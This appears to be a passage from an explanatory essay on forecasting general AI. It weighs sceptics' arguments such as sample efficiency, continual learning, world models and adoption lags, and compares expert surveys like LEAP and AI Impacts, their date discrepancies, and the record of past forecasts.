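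Just as instant coding would still leave a researcher with other work to do, faster AI research would still leave time spent waiting for results. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to get from SAR to general AI, with eight years spent on research and two waiting for results from real jobs. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the whole process takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 years. Making the research a hundred times as fast saves only about nine more months. If waiting takes up only half a year of the original ten, making the research ten times as fast cuts the total to a little under a year and a half.

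A forecast of general AI by the end of 2029 can therefore still be right if SAR arrives in 2027 and general AI takes up to two more years. Someone who sees a 60% chance of SAR by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance that general AI follows within two years, should give this route to general AI a 30% chance of succeeding by the end of 2029. METR's study is a good reason to raise the 60%, but the 50% depends on how much of the remaining work requires experience outside AI research.

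## Why do some researchers think general AI is still far off?

In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. They answered before GPT-5 existed, so the survey shows opinion at that time. The question was also about a method, not a date, so a researcher who expected someone to invent a better method in 2027 could have agreed with the majority and still expected general AI by 2029.

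The best-known sceptics argue that present methods lack an essential ability, whether to learn from few examples, to keep learning on the job, or to model the world. Others think the obstacle is the nature of work or the number of abilities that AI still lacks. Several of these researchers partly changed their minds during 2026.

### Learning from few examples

Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that AI models need far more examples than people do to learn. A person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is between 50,000 and about a million times as much. To teach a model each new skill, developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at every task, whereas a student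 might do a textbook problem once or twice.

One objection is that evolution gave people a head start. Patel replies that the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to store anything like a trained model, which takes terabytes. Another objection is that people also learn from everything they see and hear, but people born blind or deaf miss much of that information and are just as intelligent.

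A third objection is that larger models need less data, and the human brain may be larger than any model. The scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, known as Chinchilla, lets us check how much size could help. It gives a model's prediction error as:

L = E + A/N⁰·³⁴ + B/D⁰·²⁸

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. When a developer balances size and data optimally, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same error. That would reduce the data it needs by a factor of 1.82¹ᐟ⁰·²⁸, or about 8.5. Patel gives a figure of about ten and concludes that people learn in an entirely different way. But the law describes only today's kind of training, so it can't rule out a better kind.

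Inefficient learning may not matter for common tasks such as programming, because a company can train a model once on all the world's public code and use the result in billions of sessions. It does matter for tasks that are too rare or too varied to train for, and general AI has to do those as well.

Models also learn much faster within a session, from the text in front of them, than in training. François Chollet has long argued that AI handles new situations poorly, and he designed ARC-AGI-3 to expose this, according to Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*. He was right about the models of March 2026, which failed the test almost completely. But by November this weakness had shrunk greatly, at least in small game worlds.

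### Learning on the job

A model loses what it learns in a session when the session ends, unless somebody saves it. In June 2025 Patel called this lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that developers would not solve it within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, later agreed, while Dario Amodei was more optimistic, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed to the companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a browser or Excel. He argued that training models one skill at a time would waste money if developers were close to an AI that learned as people do.

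In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel sets out a serious reply from developers. New employees often need six months to become useful, so perhaps a model could keep six months of work in its context, the text it can process at one time. He says Llama 3 70B, an older open model, needs 320 kilobytes of memory per token. Six months of work is about 1,000 hours. At 2,000 words an hour and one token per word, the record would take up 640 gigabytes, over four times the size of the model. If 250 of those hours were video calls, at about a million tokens an hour, the calls would add 80 terabytes. Newer designs compress this a great deal, but the record still grows with every day of work.

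Written notes are much smaller, but Patel doubts that they can pass on a skill. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to the next beginner.

The alternative is to change the model's parameters as it works, which brings back the problem of inefficient training. The coding tool Cursor has a model that learns from its users this way, but it learns only which suggested edits people accept, and it does so from over 400 million requests a day. A single accountant's office could never supply that much data.

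Patel describes on-policy self-distillation as a possible way around this. After a long session, one version of the model still has access to everything that happened and another doesn't. Training adjusts the second version until it makes the same predictions as the first on real tasks. This teaches it the lessons of the session without making it memorise the transcript, and doesn't require a program to score the result. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI could work alongside someone for a week, get a thumbs up and absorb what it had learned, though nobody has shown that the method works for a whole job.

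Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in November he revised his forecast to 2030 at the latest. He still criticizes today's models in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), saying that they are worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". But he now expects AI researchers to find better ways for models to learn quickly, because they can measure success, for example by how fast a model masters a new video game.

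Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, accepts half of this. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large clusters of chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't dramatically change the nature of the models. If he is right, faster research would mostly improve the abilities that models already have.

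A weaker version of the objection is that scarce data will delay progress without stopping it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that if every step takes 50% longer, each step can still be shorter than the one before. For example, three steps to general AI that would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months would instead take 18, 12 and 7.5 months, raising the total from about two years to about three. A delay of that length would move a forecast of 2028 to about 2029, well short of 2045.

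Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, is the most-cited sceptic to have changed his mind. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was at least a decade away and that companies were exaggerating what agents could do (Fortune, 2025). He compared agents to interns who lacked the intelligence and context to do most of the work (*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*). He called agents "slop" that month and "alien tools" two months later (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*). In May he joined the Anthropic team that trains Claude's core knowledge and capabilities (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*).

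His reversal was about coding, and it did not include a new date for AGI. It is good evidence that an expert's opinion of agents can go out of date within two months. It is much weaker evidence about continual learning, since an agent can be an excellent programmer and still forget the project afterwards.

### A model of the world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, still rejects the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence. He called it "complete BS" in an April lecture reported by Brown University (2026). He thinks an AI needs a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions so that the AI can choose the best one before acting. At Davos in January 2026, he said he could not imagine building agents without this ability, according to Fortune (2026). He wants to train world models on video and have them predict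 objects and events, not every pixel. His company has raised over $1 billion to develop this approach, so he too has a stake in the argument.

Companies did build capable agents in 2026, and they started from language models. When GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3, it wrote a compact description of each world, recording the positions and lengths of the moving parts and what each control did, and used it to plan. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls this "extraordinarily" vindicating because he has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world. LeCun may therefore be right that agents need world models but wrong that language models can't acquire them.

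LeCun's best remaining evidence is about raw signals. At a summit in July, he said that language models are useless with data from video or industrial sensors, and pointed to the lack of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). General AI would have to edit films and notice a client's expression on a call, though it wouldn't have to control robots or cars. Vision still causes most of the mistakes that the best models make on easy questions. His argument is therefore a reason to expect AI to take longer to match humans on some digital tasks, and a much stronger reason to expect this for physical work.

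Gary Marcus expects the breakthroughs that general AI still needs to take at least a decade. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* lists them as better world models, reasoning about time and space, and the ability to find structure in raw data. Marcus himself says that Astra has made a start on world models, but that the key question is how robust this ability is. Astra's arrival supports his claim that AI needs world models but weakens his claim about how long they will take. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, wrote that the system behind OpenAI's October mathematical results could be a real step toward AGI or a clever use of proof-checking software with no generality, and that OpenAI had revealed too little to tell which.

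Marcus also has a bet with Brundage that will test his view. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, from December 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if he is at least 91% confident that AI will do eight. Last September Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of the ten.

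AI now looks close to doing two of the tasks in Marcus's bet. It may soon learn almost any new video game within hours and turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check, as Claude Fable 5.2 has done for Fermat's Last Theorem. But Marcus wins if AI fails at more than two tasks. If it can't write Pulitzer-quality books and Oscar-quality screenplays, it has to succeed at everything else, including writing bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines and making Nobel-quality discoveries with little or no human help. Most novelists and scientists would fail too, so Marcus could win even if AI could do most people's jobs.

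### Knowledge that no dataset holds

Even an AI that learned well would need something to learn from, and much of what workers know isn't written down. Patel's December essay describes a dinner with a biologist who spends part of her time deciding whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification is a textbook problem and developers could easily train a model to do it. Patel argues that this misses the point because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job is full of such small tasks. In his view, people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

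A task can also be easy to check but hard to train for. Patel gives the example of buying something online. Anyone can see whether the order went through, but a developer can't send a thousand agents to practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would block them. He expected models to improve quickly once AI could build realistic copies of popular websites and programs, and the models' scores on computer tasks did rise a lot in 2026. But nobody can make an exact copy of a court case, an election or a new business and run it a thousand times.

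As an example, the table divides the job of a recruiter who works from home for one company into parts and marks the ones the argument covers. The marks are a rough judgement.

| Part of the job | Source of the knowledge | Time until the result | Covered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing a job advert | Millions of public examples | Days | No |
| Checking applications against the advert | The documents themselves | Minutes | No |
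| Arranging interviews | Calendars | Minutes | No |
| Persuading a candidate to accept | Practice with people | Days | Partly |
| Knowing what a manager really wants | Her reactions to earlier candidates | Weeks | Yes: tacit knowledge |
| Knowing why the last two people left a team | Private conversations | – | Yes: context |
| Judging who will do well | Experience of past hires | A year or more | Yes: slow feedback |

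Slow feedback is a weaker obstacle than it seems. If the recruiter hires 20 people a year, she sees 20 results a year, and she never finds out how the people she rejected would have done. That is far too little data for reinforcement learning, but it also gives her very little to learn from, so she may not be very good at this part of the job, and the AI only has to match her. An AI that worked for 1,000 such companies could learn from 20,000 results a year if the companies agreed to share them.

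The argument is stronger for the hiring manager's preferences. A good recruiter can work them out from three rejected candidates and the manager's reaction on a video call. Data from other companies wouldn't help, so an AI that can't learn from a few examples would keep recommending unsuitable candidates.

Developers can reply that remote work leaves records, so an AI that reads every message and attends every call would start with more context than any new employee. But models are still bad at using such records, as their results on the simulated office projects showed.

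Experiments on this kind of work are still small. Wiblin describes simulated vending machines, a group of agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. A prediction Patel made in June will help to settle it. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was then. If demand has instead collapsed by 2028, unwritten knowledge was probably less of an obstacle than he thought.

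### Capability, products and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Methods can improve within months. Products take longer, because customers need them to work reliably. Adoption takes longest, because organisations have to change their procedures, and in fields such as medicine regulators and courts limit the pace. Electricity, their historical example, hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station. Factories had to change their layout before they benefited. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too.

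Most of this argument is compatible with general AI arriving soon. If a company built a system next year that could do every digital task, hospitals and banks could still take twenty years to reorganise around it. The exception is that if AI has to learn some jobs from real use, slow adoption will also slow the growth of its abilities.

A 2026 study of programmers shows the difference between the stages. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Where activity rose the most, programmers produced more than twice as much of it per release as before.

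This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but the two gaps have different implications. Between writing code and releasing a product, somebody has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix it. General AI would be able to do all of these digital tasks, so this gap is partly a sign that today's AI can't do the whole job. The gap between releases and downloads depends on users, who have limited time and may not want more apps, and general AI would not change that.

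The comparison with electricity may exaggerate the delay. General AI could rewrite a firm's procedures, connect its software and train its staff, since these are all digital tasks, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. New companies could also use AI from the start and take customers from slower ones. Laws, lack of trust and physical equipment would still slow adoption. The evidence so far fits both sides: AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly, but the wider economic returns have been slow to appear.

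### How long did earlier abilities take?

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, bases his forecast on many missing abilities rather than one. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu said that AI had gained a major new ability about every three years over the previous decade, including playing games, using language and reasoning, and that each had taken a very large increase in computing power. They thought AI still lacked many others, such as pursuing long plans coherently and using a computer well, and that computing power could not keep growing at the same rate for long. Erdil expected an AI that could replace a remote worker in around 2045.

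His current forecast is earlier. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), from 27 November, his median for full automation is 2040. If that includes physical work, as the phrase suggests, his median for general AI is 2040 or earlier. He puts the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts it at over 50%. They agree that the difference isn't huge and that either number is a reason to prepare.

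A simple model shows how the same list of missing abilities can lead to such different forecasts. Suppose general AI needs five more abilities and each takes three years on average. If developers gain them one after another, the last will arrive in about 15 years, at the end of 2041. If they work on all five at once and each arrives at random, the average wait for the last one is 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 6.9 years. The chance of having all five within three years is then:

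(1 − e⁻¹)⁵ ≈ 10%

If AI doubles the speed of research, so that each ability takes 18 months on average, the chance rises to (1 − e⁻²)⁵, or about 48%. Faster research alone can therefore move a forecaster from Erdil's range to nearly even odds, with the same list of abilities. Erdil also thinks the disagreement is about how much AI will speed up research. He gives only a 10–20% chance that, over the next three years, better AI will speed it up enough to cause an explosion of progress without many more chips. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not, and expects weaknesses such as inefficient learning to "melt away" once it happens.

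Progress in 2026 was faster than one ability every three years. Models became competent at both using computers and working out unfamiliar games that year, and Erdil himself expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027. But the list of missing abilities can also grow. People noticed how much continual learning mattered only after models became good enough to employ, and the next generation may reveal other gaps that nobody has noticed yet.

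### Arrival or consequences?

Sceptics who agree that AI is overhyped may disagree completely about when general AI will exist. The table sorts their arguments by what each would delay if correct.

| Argument | What it delays | Evidence that would weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI needs too many examples | Arrival | A model learns a rare task from a few demonstrations |
| AI doesn't learn on the job | Arrival | A model improves over a year in one job as much as a person does |
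| Language models lack a world model | Arrival for visual tasks; mostly robots | Models become reliable at work with video |
| Jobs depend on unwritten knowledge | Arrival | A model learns a manager's preferences within weeks |
| Many abilities are missing | Arrival | Several more reach human level within a year |
| Products and adoption lag behind methods | Mainly consequences | Productivity rises soon after a new ability appears |

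The arguments about examples, learning on the job and unwritten knowledge depend on much the same weakness in AI. A good method for learning from a little experience would undermine all three, so a forecaster shouldn't count them as three separate reasons for a late date. Erdil's argument would still hold, because such a method would remove only one item from his list. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would hold even after general AI arrived, so someone could consistently expect general AI in 2029 and little change in most offices by 2032.

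## What do surveys and forecasting panels say, and why do their dates differ by decades?

The people who argue about general AI in public may not represent their field, so researchers have also surveyed hundreds or thousands of people. The best-known answers are 2047, 2050 and 2116. The 2047 and 2116 dates come from the same survey, which asked some people when machines would be able to do every task and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. That change of wording moved the date by 69 years, about three times the gap between the 2028 date some company leaders give and the experts' 2050.

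### The panel behind 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly. When it began in 2025, it included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It also included 60 superforecasters, who have top records in past tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, and about 1,400 members of the public.

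Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely it is that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, in what year. It defined AGI as AI on sale at a limited price that outperforms professionals in the top tenth at nearly all their non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% probability of agreement. Assuming agreement is reached, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

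People who quote only the 2050 date leave out the 80% chance that the panel will agree at some point this century. The dates assume that it will, so the overall chance of agreement by a given date is the stated chance multiplied by 0.8.

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

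The estimated chance therefore reaches 50% after 2050, in about 2057 if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. The same calculation puts the superforecasters' estimate of the chance by 2047 at 40%.

The multiplication is only approximate, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median year. Suppose three experts put the chance that AGI arrives this century at 100%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 50%, 90% and 20%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two numbers gives 50%, 72% and 8%, and the median of those is 50%.

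These answers imply a low chance of general AI within three years. If the 20% chance by 2039 is spread evenly over the period, about 5 percentage points of it fall before the end of 2029. The panel didn't give a number for 2029, and the true figure could be lower if most experts expect progress to come closer to 2039.

The same experts expected AI to become good at long software tasks much sooner. Their median date for 80% success on METR's eight-hour tasks was 2030, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. So the experts' median dates for AI that can reliably do a day's programming and AI that can do nearly everyone's office work are about twenty years apart.

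Even 2030 is later than METR's trend implies. When the survey began, the best measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. It would have to double 2.4 times to reach eight hours, which would take until autumn 2027 at one doubling every seven months, the slower of METR's two rates. The panel may have expected a slowdown, or many of its members may not have extrapolated the trend. If they didn't, their date for AGI may also leave out some of the recent acceleration.

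### Every task or every occupation?

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys on this question. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the combined forecast of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey. They gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The dates for every occupation were later, with a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

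The two milestones are nearly the same. AI Impacts describes the first as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is reached when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second milestone should come no later than the first.

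AI Impacts asked some respondents one question and the rest the other, so no individual researcher necessarily contradicted themselves. But the groups were large, and the 69-year gap is far too big to be due to chance. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz called the survey "full of contradictions".

Part of the explanation may be that the word "occupation" makes people think about whether society would let a machine be a surgeon or a judge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, states that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the definition requires only that a machine "could be built". If specialists in forecasting read adoption into the question, many busy respondents probably did too.

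The word "task" may also lead people to picture something small, such as translating a page, and forget the hardest tasks, so that they give too early a date for all of them. This explanation would make the researchers' date of 2047 too early, while the other explanation would make 2116 too late. We can't tell from the survey which effect is larger.

Both questions also include physical work, such as plumbing and nursing, and require machines to be cheaper than people as well as better. General AI requires neither physical work nor lower cost, so a respondent who answered consistently should give it an earlier date than either milestone, though these answers don't show how much earlier.

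### From thousands of answers to one date

The survey asked about timing in two ways. Some respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of happening, and others gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. Each person answered for three probabilities or three years, and the analysts fitted a smooth curve through that person's answers.

The analysts then had to combine the curves, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines how much the results depend on such choices. Suppose three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2047 at 10%, 20% and 90%. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%, so using the mean instead of the median doubles the combined forecast. Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He prefers a range like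 this to a single median year, and the range better shows how little the respondents agree.

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey, according to its *FAQ*, which also describes the steps AI Impacts took to limit bias from the low response rate. Such bias could matter a great deal. If a fifth of the field expected human-level AI soon, and these researchers were twice as likely as the others to respond, they would make up a third of the respondents. The bias could also run the other way, if the researchers who expect human-level AI soonest are too busy building it to respond.

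The series is most useful for showing how opinion has changed. The date for every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). In the next survey, a year later, that date was 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation had moved from 2164 to 2116. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those two surveys. A shift that large suggests that many researchers had not held a firm opinion before, or had missed a good deal of progress until they could try it themselves.

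AI Impacts carried out its latest survey round in December 2024 and released the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought". The respondents had seen OpenAI's first reasoning models but not GPT-5, and coding agents barely worked at the time. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still gave 2047 as the newest median from a large expert survey, although that survey's respondents had answered in 2023.

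### Anthropic's staff and the public

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its employees and the American public nearly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported that 91% of the staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

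The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues therefore suggest that the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theories of the labour market. Among the staff, 59% say AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

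Anthropic's staff have the advantage of using the best models every day, including some that the public can't try. But their work is unusually easy for AI because much of it is programming, and people who expect AI to matter enormously are more likely to apply for a job there. An engineer who sees AI take over most of her own work may overestimate how soon it will take over most of a therapist's.

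The samples also differ. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an online panel that people choose to join, and weighted their answers to match the population, while the 1,334 employees answered an internal poll, which Anthropic didn't weight (Park, 2026, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, roughly "A study of differing expectations of AI progress by 2030").

Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysts left those people out. If 15% chose it on the Nobel question, the 39% who said yes were only about 33% of everyone asked. The staff had no such option, although they could skip a question. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen five points in a month to 44%, still 47 points below the staff's.

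Neither question measures when respondents expect general AI. A model could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still be unable to run a meeting. The question about the respondent's own job comes closer because it concerns the full range of a person's work, but its threshold is 80% of the job, and the remaining 20% may be the hardest part for AI.

### Forecasters who changed their dates

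Small forecasting groups can revise a date in days, whereas a large survey may take more than a year to appear. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on 19 November that one such group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. That cuts the expected wait, measured from November, from about four and a half years to about one and a half.

In early 2026, the continuously updated median on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, put the first general AI system in the early 2030s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also places the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s. Both estimates predate METR's study of Anthropic, so they don't reflect the news that led other forecasters to revise their dates.

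The Metaculus question has unusually concrete rules. A single AI system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which expert judges use text, images and sound to try to tell it from a person. It must also do well on a wide range of exam questions, solve programming problems like those set in job interviews, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions when connected to suitable robotic equipment.

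These rules make the question much easier to settle than one about "human-level" AI, but they test for something different. An AI that could do every digital task might fail because no robot hand was good enough to build the car. A system could also pass all four tests and still be unable to keep an accountant's job for a year. The date also depends on someone running the tests and announcing the result. The Metaculus date could therefore be earlier or later than the date the same forecasters would give for general AI.

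### Where the differences come from

The surveys let us roughly estimate the size of several causes of disagreement. Each comparison in the table changes mainly one thing, but only the one on wording might be a controlled experiment.

| What changes | Comparison | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | Every task or every occupation, 2023 | 69 years |
| Date of the survey | Every task, 2022 or 2023 | 13 years |
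| Date of the forecast | Sentinel's earlier and later dates | About 3 years |
| People, with the same question | LEAP's experts or superforecasters | 3 years |
| People, with the same question | Anthropic's staff or US adults | 91% or 39% for a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 |

The effect of differing definitions on these dates is harder to measure, because few people give dates for more than one milestone. Mowshowitz distinguishes six events that a "timeline" can refer to, including the development of a system with particular abilities, its effects on the physical world, and the point at which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

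In the first three rounds of LEAP, computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 people from industry worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the panel provides little evidence of what the staff of those companies think.

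Individual experts disagree much more than the groups do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's first report, found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if we could identify the best forecaster on the panel and use only that person's forecast, we would still have a wide range of dates.

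The panel's views also seem to change slowly. The institute has twice asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. In the nine months between the two surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. This gives little reason to expect a jump like Sentinel's in the panel's date for AGI, though it doesn't show how far that date has moved since May.

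### Questions that wait for agreement

LEAP asks its own panel to decide which AGI forecasts were right, but the panel might not agree until long after such a system exists. The delay might be several years if panelists needed to see the system work in accounting firms, courts and clinics before voting yes, particularly if they had to be persuaded that it covered every occupation.

Forecasts of what a panel will say can also confuse readers. In 2025 LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match when that date came. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

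Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. Similarly, a panellist who was certain that the outcome would be ambiguous, and that 23% of the panel would call it rapid progress, should answer 23%. A second panellist, who saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid and otherwise expected no votes for rapid progress, should also answer 23%. Their answers are the same even though the first panellist thinks obviously rapid progress is impossible.

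The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. A co-author still defended the format because it lets the institute reward accurate forecasts on a question with no objective answer.

The critics also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots make coffee in some homes. Participants who expected less could only choose "slow". The author replied that the panel understood "best match" to include even slower progress, and that some participants thought the slow scenario had already happened. If experts disagree that much about the present, some of their disagreement about 2030 comes from disagreement about what AI can do today.

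The 2026 AGI question avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities because forecasters directly estimate the chance that a majority will agree. Their forecasts still include the delay before the majority agrees.

### The same forecast on the same terms

Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, while LEAP's median expert gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050. Better definitions would not make all forecasters agree, although these two forecasts might at first seem to differ only because they predict different things.

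But Lifland and colleagues use the stricter human standard. If their forecast for this harder milestone is right, the abilities in LEAP's question will arrive at least as early, so adjusting for the difference in standards widens the gap between the two forecasts.

LEAP's question is also narrower because the system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as a person, and convince most of the panel. If meeting these conditions takes two years, we should compare the early forecast of 35–65% with the roughly 5% chance LEAP gave for the end of 2029. There is also some chance that no company will sell the system by then, perhaps because it is more valuable for internal research. If that chance is one in five, the early forecast falls to 28–52%.

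Lifland and colleagues also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, whereas the LEAP panel had to allow for one. A 25% chance of a slowdown that pushes the date past 2029 would lower the range again, to 21–39%. These adjustments are illustrative and fairly generous to the view that the two sides agree, but the early forecast is still about four to eight times as high as LEAP's.

| Step | Lifland and colleagues | LEAP's median expert |
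| --- | --- | --- |
| Published milestones, by the end of 2027 | 35–65% | About 2% |
| Two more years for sale, price and agreement | 35–65% | About 5% |
| One chance in five that nobody sells it in time | 28–52% | About 5% |
| One chance in four of a long slowdown | 21–39% | About 5% |

Part of the remaining gap is due to timing. The LEAP panel answered six months before METR's study appeared, and even in August the most optimistic member of the AI Futures Project gave only a 50% chance of fully automated AI research before 2029. But even if the LEAP experts doubled their 5% estimate because of the study, it would still be well below the bottom of the other range. Mowshowitz read the same study and agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, while Lifland and colleagues consider it likely.

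So most of this gap is a factual disagreement over how much AI will accelerate its own development and how quickly an AI that is good at research would learn everyone else's job. Shane Legg, by contrast, is forecasting a less capable AI than the panel is. His provisional estimate of 65%, which Digg reported in November 2026, is for an AI with roughly an ordinary person's abilities, which might be unable to do even one professional's job. Someone could consistently accept both forecasts if they expected the step from an ordinary person to a top-tenth professional in every occupation to take a couple of decades.

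Two findings are reasons to give the panel's late dates less weight than its size suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute itself concluded, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on a coding benchmark, and Todd found that superforecasters had also predicted slower progress than occurred. But a benchmark is much narrower than an occupation, so a forecaster can underestimate progress on a benchmark and still be right about an occupation.

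## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many similar forecasts. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected a machine with an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010.

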